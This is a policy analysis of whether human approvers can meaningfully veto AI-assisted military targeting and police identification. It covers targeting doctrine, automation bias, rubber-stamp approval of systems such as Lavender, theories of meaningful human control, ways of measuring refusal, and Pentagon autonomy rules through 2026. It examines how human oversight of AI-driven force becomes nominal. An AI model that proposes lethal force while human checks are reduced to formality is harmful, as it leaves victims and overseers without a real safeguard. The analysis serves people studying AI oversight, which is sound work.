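# Rubber-stamp approval: whether a human in the loop can really refuse automated force

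## How a person comes to approve a machine's target

Armed forces and police use software to search for people, buildings and vehicles they might use force against. Their rules commonly require a person, the approver, to consent before anyone fires a weapon or makes an arrest based on what the software finds. The requirement exists so that a human can refuse the use of force.

On 16 September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan human rights body of the US House of Representatives, that an approval button does not by itself show human control. The person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge what the software proposes, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial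 Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among the concerns that prompted the hearing.

That spring, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and a Pentagon official added that a human operator "has always been in the loop," according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. In May, Vice President J.D. Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that military personnel must keep the final say, Defense Daily reported in *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*.

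These positions are compatible. Mysyshyn did not deny that a person approves, and Hegseth's statement would be true even if that person pressed "yes" a thousand times without reading. They disagree about what the approval is worth, which depends on what has happened to a target before the approver sees it.

### From sensor to strike

In military usage, targeting means choosing what to act against and matching a response to it. The American doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the work into six phases: the commander sets objectives, staffs develop and rank targets, planners compare weapons, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. The phases overlap in practice. For the approver, it is more useful to divide the work by the points at which somebody could say no.

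Suppose an army suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a city is holding ammunition. The warehouse first appears in sensor data, such as satellite images, intercepted calls and drone video. No person looks at most of this data, which is why the army uses software. At this stage a person has nothing to refuse, because no one has proposed anything yet. In the Iran war of 2026, Lyngaas's sources said, AI tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted such data and flagged potential targets for commanders.

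Next, a detection program draws a box around the warehouse in an image, or a scoring program rates how closely it resembles known ammunition stores. Anything that scores above a threshold goes forward, so whoever sets the threshold has already made much of the approver's decision. In an invented example, an area holds 10,000 buildings, 100 of them ammunition stores. The software catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others, so it flags 90 real stores and 99 ordinary buildings. Its maker could truthfully advertise an error rate of about 1 percent, but an approver who did the job properly would still have to refuse more than half of the flagged buildings.

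Sensors also often cannot detect what makes something a target. American doctrine defines a target by the function it performs for the enemy. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, includes any area, structure, object, person or group of people against which a force can usefully act, and the United States entered a reservation to keep its narrower definition. But function is often invisible, and an edition of *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, since revised, warned that conclusions about it can involve speculation and a lot of inference. A camera may show a roof, trucks and perhaps a guard, but a person or a program has to infer that the crates inside hold shells.

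The warehouse becomes a nomination when an analyst, a command or a system proposes it as a target. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses department-wide, moves a detection into what Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, called a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. He said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow, but any of those people might have noticed that the warehouse looked wrong.

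The next step is vetting, in which an analyst checks that the intelligence behind a nomination is accurate and current. For example, a furniture firm may have taken over a building still listed as a store. The analyst can stop the nomination by reporting that the evidence no longer holds up, but an outdated record gets through if nobody looks for a newer one. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), outdated data likely led to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

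Validation is the check that striking the target would be lawful and within the commander's instructions. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises and can object, but the commander decides. On paper, the Pentagon takes both checks seriously, with a separate enclosure for them in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01*, the instruction that sets standards for developing targets. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quoted a warning from one edition that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

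Once planners have a weapon in mind, they estimate the harm to civilians. Van Hoofstat's (2017) teaching slides on targeting include a sample card for a headquarters in Tripoli. The weapon is a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb, and the collateral damage level is 5, which requires a casualty estimate. The estimate is written as "D:250, N:12", presumably 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, because the card also carries the condition "Night time attack only". So a reviewer can approve a strike with conditions, and a condition of this kind may save more lives than most refusals would. The U.S. Air Force has since added requirements on civilian harm to its targeting doctrine, reissued on 1 May 2026 (*Doctrine Quarterly*, 2026).

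The same card shows how little information may reach the person who signs. Its evidence for the building's identification consists of two abbreviations, one for human sources and one for intercepted signals. A real target folder holds far more than a slide does, but the extra material can inform the decision only if somebody opens the folder.

In planned operations, the commander or a delegate then approves a prioritised list, on which the warehouse may be one of many targets. Sensitive targets, where the likely harm to civilians or the political fallout passes a national threshold, need review at a higher level. The lists can be long. General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, said that US Central Command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. One person approving a thousand targets a day would have about 86 seconds for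 each. Spending twenty minutes on each would take fourteen people on duty around the clock, which is not many for a command of that size. Speed alone therefore doesn't rule out scrutiny, but someone has to decide to fund the staff.

All of this assumes planned targeting, which doctrine calls deliberate. Dynamic targeting covers whatever turns up too late to be in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which soldiers call the kill chain. Vetting, the legal check, the harm estimate and the approval all have to happen before "engage". Dynamic targeting is where officials most want software to save time. Al-Sibai's *Pentagon Official Boasts That AI Is Helping The Military Kill People Faster* reports that in January 2025 Radha Plumb, then the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke of speeding up the kill chain and promised in the same interview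 that humans would always be involved in the decision to use force.

The person who carries out the strike is the last one who can stop it. A pilot who sees children in the yard can break off. Analysts assess the damage afterwards, which is too late to spare the warehouse but may help spare the next building on the list.

Police work follows a shorter version of this process. A face-recognition program flags the photographs in a database that most closely match a still from a shop camera, or a plate reader flags a passing car that matches a list of stolen ones. An officer reviews the flag, looks for other evidence and either drops it or pursues it. A judge may have to sign a warrant, and the officer at the door can still decide that this is the wrong man. Unlike the people in the warehouse, the suspect is protected by a judge outside the police chain of command when a warrant is needed, and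 someone wrongly arrested is alive to contest it. At the roadside, though, one officer may review the match and make the arrest within a minute or two, with no lawyer or analyst involved.

### What "in the loop" covers

Engineers and lawyers classify these arrangements by the person's place in the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts with nobody approving or supervising it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes fully autonomous weapons this way, as systems that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, gave Schogol the example of a weapon that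 fires when a sensor detects movement.

The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. In the loop, the warehouse stays up. On the loop, it comes down.

Most of the software in this account is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets or suspects and formally leaves the decision to a person. Hegseth's claim is so hard to contradict because a decision-support system by definition makes no lethal decisions, however little time the person spends on each nomination. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that militaries are now bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh civilian harm. If one system supplies the detection, the choice of weapon and the harm estimate, these stages no longer check each other independently, because an early error can carry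 through all of them and make their agreement look like corroboration.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An approver with this bias may act on the machine's errors, such as by accepting a warehouse as a target because the software wrongly marked it as one. The approver may also miss what the machine fails to flag, such as by overlooking the clinic next door because no warning appeared.

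Keating sees automation bias in an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an "entirely false" intelligence report, in which an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake. Whoever had to approve the boarding would have received the error already written up as intelligence. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but it remains a guess because CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers who never question their sources existed long before AI. She thinks it has now become easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

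Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects a machine's advice even though the machine is more reliable. An approver who does this looks conscientious. People remember Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly declined to pass on a computer's warning of an American missile launch. If the missiles had been real, the same decision would have looked like a fatal prejudice against a working computer.

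An approval is a rubber stamp if the approver would have given it whatever the nomination contained. According to reporting in *+972 Magazine* that Keating cites, Israeli personnel often served as a rubber stamp for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets. By itself, a long run of approvals proves little about whether the approver would have refused a bad nomination, because an attentive approver with an excellent list could leave the same record.

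The dispute at the hearing rests on the distinction between a real veto and a nominal one. A veto is real if the approver has the information, time, authority and protection needed to refuse, and does refuse when refusal is warranted. A nominal veto exists on paper but lacks one or more of those conditions. For the warehouse, the information might be last week's image, and the time might be the ten minutes needed to study it. Authority means that a "no" ends the matter instead of sending the nomination to a colleague more likely to approve it, and protection means that refusing does not end the approver's career. Because the veto must also be used when warranted, an approver who has all four but still approves a bad nomination has not shown a real veto.

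### Why anyone wants a person who might refuse

The usual argument for having a person approve targets is that a second look catches mistakes. This is a good argument, but it could stop holding if software becomes reliably better than people at telling an ammunition store from a furniture depot. The second look would then add delay and, through algorithm aversion (distrust of software even when it is more accurate), some errors of its own. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that urges immediate policy attention to autonomous targeting, concedes that there is a serious case for autonomy because AI processes information at scales and speeds that no human team can match.

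The political argument holds even if the machine makes no mistakes. Rulers who wanted to use force on a large scale have needed many people to carry it out, and some of those people refused. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers who had been ordered to fire on crowds mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. In Beijing in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the demonstrators, but he went to prison and other officers took the troops in. Refusal is a much stronger check when it spreads than when the person who refuses is easy to replace.

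Better software does not restore this check. If a government wants to find everyone who organised a strike, an accurate system endangers the organisers more than an inaccurate one. Campaigners were already raising this worry in 2012, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic argued in an appeal carried by Common Dreams (2012) that armed robots would undermine the non-legal checks on killing civilians, such as compassion. The Lantos Commission took up the domestic side in May 2018, when Anderson (2018) submitted testimony on human rights inside authoritarian states, titled *Likely Impacts of Emerging Artificial Intelligence Software Agents*.

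One objection is that people are an unreliable check. Many soldiers have obeyed atrocious orders, and fear and hatred, which a machine doesn't have, have driven some of the worst killing. An officer with the discretion to spare a crowd can also use it to take revenge. This objection applies more to soldiers who can act freely than to approvers, because someone who can only accept or reject what the software proposes cannot start a massacre that nobody proposed. An approver can still do harm by refusing a strike that would have saved lives, and defenders of the veto have to accept that.

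The harder problem is that fewer people may be in a position to refuse, because force that once took a battalion may now take only an operator, a lawyer and a commander. If one person in twenty would refuse a given order, a battalion of 600 would contain about thirty refusers, who may or may not be enough to stop it. Three people picked at random would include at least one refuser only about 14 percent of the time. If each of the three holds a real veto, that one refuser can stop the strike, which no single soldier in the battalion could do. But a government that wants the strike has reason to choose people it expects to approve it.

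## Theory: the conditions that make a veto real, and how to measure one

Suppose a government orders the arrest of everyone who organised a strike, and its software produces a list of 1,000 people. A hundred of them organised nothing, including one who shares a name with an organiser and another who lent somebody a van. An approver who removes those hundred has corrected the software's mistakes, while one who also refuses the other nine hundred, because nobody should go to prison for organising a strike, has refused the policy. Both are vetoes, but they require different things of the approver.

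An approver can spend a career catching mistakes without ever refusing a policy. A police lawyer, for example, might check every name, call employers to confirm people's whereabouts, and reject the weak cases. The arrests that go ahead would be accurate, and her diligence would even help the government by preventing arrests of harmless people that could end up in the newspapers. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a similar argument about public-sector software. Even an ideal overseer, who accepts every accurate output and rejects every bad one, could not prevent the harm from a system that violates people's rights when it works. Such an overseer would also make it harder for critics to argue that the agency should never have bought the system.

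Refusing a policy takes less information than catching mistakes does. General Xu could refuse without knowing more about the demonstrators in Beijing, but he had to be willing to go to prison.

Military staffs have a partial version of this division. In British targeting doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. The article imagines an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret talks about a ceasefire. Even software that identified and located him perfectly would not settle whether to strike him. Still, a policy adviser normally takes the aims of the war as given, so the adviser's question is much narrower than the one Xu asked.

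### Four accounts of oversight

Most theorists of oversight have focused on catching mistakes and on who is responsible for those that get through. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. Someone whose task is to press a button whenever a light comes on helps cause a strike but doesn't control it. In their view, control requires "tracking" and "tracing".

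Tracking means that the people and software together respond to the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a method detects no children at a target, and there are none. The result is correct, but the method tracks the children only if it would have detected them had they been there. In another example, an image classifier seemed to separate wolves from huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. By the same test, a person's approval is a rubber stamp if they would have given it even when the facts called for refusal.

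Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail when programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine.

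This account protects refusal less than its name suggests. The person with the right understanding may be a designer, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open that a future weapon could be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves its individual attacks. Both conditions also hold when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, because the weapon does what he wants and responsibility can be traced to him. The two authors accept this and say that control is necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system. An arrangement could therefore pass their test even if nobody in it would refuse the policy.

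A group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers based in Germany put the individual overseer at the centre, which makes their account easier to apply to approvers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that overseers are effective if and only if they have four things:

- causal power, meaning that they can make a real difference to the risk;
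- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including what they could do about it and what would follow;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on any available course and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly.

A person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so the group summarizes effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. These conditions all come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The group doesn't set a threshold, which is reasonable for a general theory but leaves armies and police forces to set their own.

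Their examples of failure also apply to automated force. A "pseudo-option" is a choice that only seems to change anything, such as pressing a disconnected stop button or objecting to an office that ignores the overseer's objections by default. If a refused nomination moves to the next approver on shift, "refuse" is a pseudo-option. Self-control can fail because the work is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. Having to explain their decisions may make approvers more attentive, but if they must file a report only when they overrule the software, some will let a doubtful case through because they can't think how they would justify stopping it.

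Fitting intentions are the difficult part of the theory. Sterz and colleagues define them as intentions that fit the overseer's role "or some other relevant standard", so a lot depends on which role or standard is chosen. If the role is to protect people's rights, the lawyer who refuses to approve any arrest of strikers has fitting intentions. If her police chief defines the role as approving accurate arrests quickly, she is doing the job badly. Role conflict makes this worse, as in their example of a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also watch for unfairness in the software that ranks them. A targeting officer whose superiors count strikes is in a similar position.

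Green is more pessimistic about whether overseers can do even the narrower job. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule an agency can satisfy by adding almost any human. Fourteen stressed human discretion. Seven asked for "meaningful" human input, but none defined it precisely. Green finds that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, and that the policies therefore lend respectability to faulty tools.

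His best example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if it may never change one, nobody needs it. A military lawyer faces the same difficulty when defending a targeting system on the grounds that the analysts would have chosen the same targets without it.

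Green's argument about legitimacy is more secure than his argument about human performance, because it applies even to an ideal overseer and so doesn't depend on how well people perform. His evidence on performance was a reading of the research as of 2021, and he allows that better design could improve it. Sterz and colleagues reviewed much of the same literature, called the results mixed, and pointed to operators who had caught automated errors. Green's remedy puts the burden on the agency, which would have to justify in writing why it should use the tool at all, produce evidence that people can oversee it, and win approval from the public or an elected body before switching it on. This suits a city police department much better than a secret targeting cell, although a legislature could ask for the evidence in closed session.

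If the approver often cannot prevent the error, the signature must serve some other purpose, possibly to supply someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that crushes to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

She compares three accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators knew something was wrong, but no instrument directly showed how much cooling water the steam generators held. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that they should have left running. Newspapers blamed human error. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilots in principle had enough information and time to recover from a stall. However, the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected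 the reading and the stall warning stopped. It came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people aboard died, and American headlines concentrated on the pilots. With the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, the screen indicated that a dose had not been delivered when it had, so technicians gave it again. The press blamed the computer, perhaps because investigators had spent months on the cause before the story broke.

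Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she grants that automation has made flying much safer. But the Air France case shows that an operator can have the facts on the display and be worse off because of them. A targeting screen that flashes a warning whenever somebody rejects a high-scoring nomination would have a similar effect.

A person blamed after an event may not have felt responsible beforehand. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had a choice. If approvers react similarly, they will be less vigilant when an organisation gives them nothing to decide, while the public still believes that a responsible person checked.

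### Six conditions

A real veto needs information, time, authority and protection, and these accounts add competence and willingness to the list.

| Condition | What the approver needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence about this nomination, some of it from outside the system that proposed it | The file contains a score and two abbreviations |
| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence and still stop the action | The queue allows seconds for each case |
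| Competence | The training to recognise a bad nomination and the ways this software goes wrong | A new recruit approves strikes in a city he couldn't find on a map |
| Authority to stop | A refusal that ends the matter unless new evidence turns up | The nomination goes to a colleague who will say yes |
| Protection | No punishment or lost promotion for refusing | Only those who refuse have to explain themselves |
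| Willingness | The intention to refuse when refusal is warranted | The approver wants the strike, or has stopped caring |

Information and authority correspond to epistemic access and causal power. Sterz and colleagues say time pressure can undermine both, and they leave competence out of their definition because it works through the other conditions. Time and competence each have their own row here because an institution can supply one and withhold the other. For instance, a force can give its approvers an hour per case but no training. Willingness corresponds to fitting intentions, and the difficulty about roles still applies. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies their theory to job design, suggests that a more satisfying job could make good intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad ones.

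None of the four accounts treats protection for the person who refuses as a separate condition. Such a condition follows most naturally from the theory of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on, which excuses people who act under coercive threats because the threat overrides their own judgement. A soldier who expects a court martial for refusing is close to that position. The accounts probably omit protection because much of this literature deals with civilian settings, where an overseer who refuses risks little.

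Approvers mainly need information, time and competence to catch mistakes, because few commanders want to bomb a furniture depot and an approver who spots one may even be thanked. Refusing a policy depends more on authority, protection and willingness. An army could spend generously on helping approvers catch mistakes while making sure that they never refuse a policy.

### Reading the record of refusals

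Outsiders can seldom inspect these conditions directly. They are more likely to get a number such as the override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. That rate is a poor guide by itself. Suppose two reviewers get the same list of 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong by the policy's own standard.

| | Wrong nominations refused (of 100) | Sound nominations refused (of 900) | Override rate | Share of refusals that were correct |
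|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2 | 18 | 2.0% | 10% |
| Reviewer B | 80 | 18 | 9.8% | 82% |

A refuses 2 percent of the wrong nominations and 2 percent of the sound ones, which someone drawing lots could also do. One in ten of A's refusals is correct, the same as the share of wrong nominations in the pile, so A's refusal is no evidence about whether a nomination is wrong. Of the 980 nominations A approves, 98 are wrong, still exactly 10 percent. Of the 902 that B approves, 20 are wrong, or about 2 percent, and a nomination that B refuses is probably wrong.

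The standard tool for separating the two is signal detection theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with automated classifiers. It splits performance into sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and a criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before acting. In the simplest version the evidence for each kind of case follows a bell curve, and sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

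$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong nominations refused}) - z(\text{share of sound nominations refused})$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A's two proportions are equal, so A's *d′* is 0. B's *d′* is about 2.9, which is very good.

B's criterion for refusing can change while B's ability to tell sound nominations from wrong ones stays the same. If B became quicker to refuse, B could catch about 95 of the wrong nominations but would also refuse about 90 sound ones. Which setting is better depends on how common bad nominations are and how much harm each kind of error does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) includes a formula for the best criterion once those numbers are known, but somebody must first decide how many missed ammunition stores are as bad as one bombed clinic. The choice of interface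 can also shift the criterion without anyone intending it, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the machine, don't reveal the shift.

A low override rate can also have an innocent explanation. Suppose better vetting removes 95 of the 100 wrong nominations before B sees them. B, working as before, now refuses 4 of the remaining 5 and the same 18 sound ones. That is 22 refusals in 905 cases, or 2.4 percent, which would look just like A's rate in a press release. A high rate is no better as evidence, since a reviewer who refused every tenth case without reading it would have a rate of 10 percent, slightly above B's original rate. Green notes that some European guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. He objects that if officials don't trust a tool without a large number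 of overrides, they should fix it or stop using it.

Calculating sensitivity requires knowing which nominations were wrong, and in war that knowledge is incomplete. Investigators may visit a building after a strike, but hardly anyone checks whether a refused target really was an ammunition store. One way around this is to add known false nominations, called seeded errors, to the queue and count how many the reviewer stops.

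No version of the table measures whether a reviewer refuses the policy itself. In the example of the 1,000 strike organisers, a reviewer C who refused every name on principle would refuse the right names as often as the wrong ones and so, like A, would show no ability to tell them apart. B, who has the excellent score, has sent 882 people to prison for organising a strike and another 20 who had not organised one. The 18 refusals counted as B's mistakes are also ambiguous, because they may be errors or they may be people B recognised as organisers and chose to let go. Only the reasons for a refusal could distinguish the two, and an approver without protection has a strong motive to record a false one.

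### How long a real review takes

A hypothetical list has 37,000 names and a 10 percent error rate, so 3,700 of the names are wrong. A reviewer spends 20 seconds on each name. These figures echo what Israeli intelligence officers told reporters about Lavender. At that pace, one person could finish the list in about 206 hours, or five to six weeks of ordinary office days. At 30 minutes a name, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for a hundred reviewers.

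Suppose that half-hour reviews catch errors at B's rate and 20-second reviews at A's. The half-hour reviews would then catch 2,960 of the wrong names and the 20-second reviews 74. Catching the other 2,886 would take about 18,300 extra hours of work, or a little over six hours per person. A commander who says there was no time is in effect judging that those people were not worth six hours each, unless the targets would have escaped in the meantime. Sometimes they would have, but a list of 37,000 suggests a campaign planned in advance.

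The assumption that half an hour turns A into B is optimistic, because extra time helps only if the file contains something to find and the approver knows how to find it. A force might let software clear the easy cases and save the long reviews for the doubtful ones. Sterz and colleagues list this as a possible aid to oversight. It works if the software can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it wrongly rates the van owner's case as certain, nobody will give that case a half-hour review.

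### Adding a second approver

Hiring more people can also help by letting more than one reviewer check each name. If two reviewers each miss half of the errors, independently of each other, together they miss a quarter. On the list of 37,000, that cuts the wrong names approved from 1,850 to 925. But two reviewers also refuse more sound nominations, since either can stop a case. If each wrongly refuses 2 percent, together they refuse almost 4 percent.

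Adding reviewers catches more errors only if their misses are at least partly independent. Suppose that half of the wrong nominations contain a visible contradiction, such as a man recorded in two cities on the same evening, and that the other half rest on an old record that looks in order. Every careful reader given the same file catches the first half and misses the second. Ten such readers together still miss 50 percent, but each case they approve now has ten signatures. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several safeguards together.

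The Minab school strike may be an example. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reporting that analysts knew parts of the American target database relevant to Minab were out of date. A former analyst said records went years without review, although the rules required revalidation every three to five years. Any number of approvers reading that database would have agreed with one another, so one person with a recent photograph or a telephone number for the school would have been a more useful check.

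The EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify certain biometric identifications separately, The Conversation reported. How much this achieves depends on whether they examine different evidence or only work apart. Even reviewers who don't influence each other can lose their independence if they see the machine's answer first, because they then tend to notice whatever agrees with it.

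*Beyond AI advice* (2026) studies an arrangement that avoids this. A person and the machine judge the case without seeing each other's answers, and a second person decides when they disagree. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time and each person 80 percent, and their errors are independent, the combination is right 92.8 percent of the time, more often than any of them alone. This makes the arrangement attractive for catching mistakes, but it also lets the second person overrule the first person's refusal. If an officer refused to arrest strikers, the decision would pass to a colleague.

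## What the rules require of the approver

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023) requires designers to leave the people who command and operate these weapons room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A designer can meet this requirement by giving the operator a chance to use judgement, even if the operator never does. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war.

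Many approvers fall outside the directive because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program that ranks warehouses as targets for a commander is ordinarily not a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026) proposes closing this gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

### The approver as an exemption

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and rank targets, show them to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator controls the final selection. Under this definition, an operator who presses "yes" after a program marks a warehouse has selected that target.

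Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before operational use. At the second review, the officials must verify that the interface and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews, so putting an approver in the loop removes the senior check on whether people can exercise judgement over the weapon. The exemption makes sense if the approver can really refuse, but it also applies if the veto is only nominal. Semi-autonomous weapons must still go through ordinary testing, legal review and operator training.

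The senior review has also been rare. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 an official told the same outlet that the process had started, without naming any weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

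The Pentagon cites this directive as the basis for its statement that a human operator "has always been in the loop", as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 rewrite that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy, and the rewrite didn't add it. The statement may well be true of how American forces have behaved, but the directive sets out a process for approving weapons that attack with no further human input.

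Sometimes only an operating procedure keeps the approver in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. An army could drop that step without changing the hardware, although under the directive it would then need the senior approvals.

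### What the directive gives the operator

The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows the system's status and that makes clear how to switch its functions on and off. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit the data sources. An operator with all of this would know that the software was running properly, but the directive does not require the interface to show when the warehouse was last photographed.

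The rules focus most on competence. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and must periodically review whether operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy.

The policy sets no minimum time for a decision. Its only timeframe concerns how long the weapon may take to complete its attack.

The directive gives the operator of a supervised autonomous weapon only partial authority. The operator must be able to terminate an engagement, but the directive doesn't settle what happens when the operator refuses and the commander still wants the strike. It doesn't protect an operator who refuses, so any protection comes from the general law on unlawful orders.

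The directive is also almost entirely about mistakes. It aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a commander intends to strike the organisers of a protest and the weapon hits them, the engagement was intended, so any objection has to be based on the law of war or other rules.

For AI, the directive relies on the Pentagon's ethical principles and on a plan for putting them into practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found 29 of the plan's 64 tasks incomplete in April 2026. The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)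 reports that four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction.

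### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and its account appears in The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from "human in the loop" systems, in which "a human initiates actions", to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

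This use of "in the loop" is stricter than the usual one. A commander who approves a warehouse as a target after software proposed it is in the loop in the ordinary sense, but the software took the first step. Much current practice may therefore fall between the doctrine's two stages. The second stage amounts to a human on the loop, unless the system is built to wait for consent.

The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. It says the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems, but it also calls for caution about relying on AI output without human oversight, and for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the doctrine does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for what they strike. The chapter also suggests that AI could corroborate target data by comparing several platforms, which would help an approver only if the platforms observed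 the target separately.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to define "appropriate" or to protect a person who refuses. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", and a separate section orders an AI training curriculum for national security staff within 120 days. The memorandum also seeks to remove one possible source of refusal by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend.

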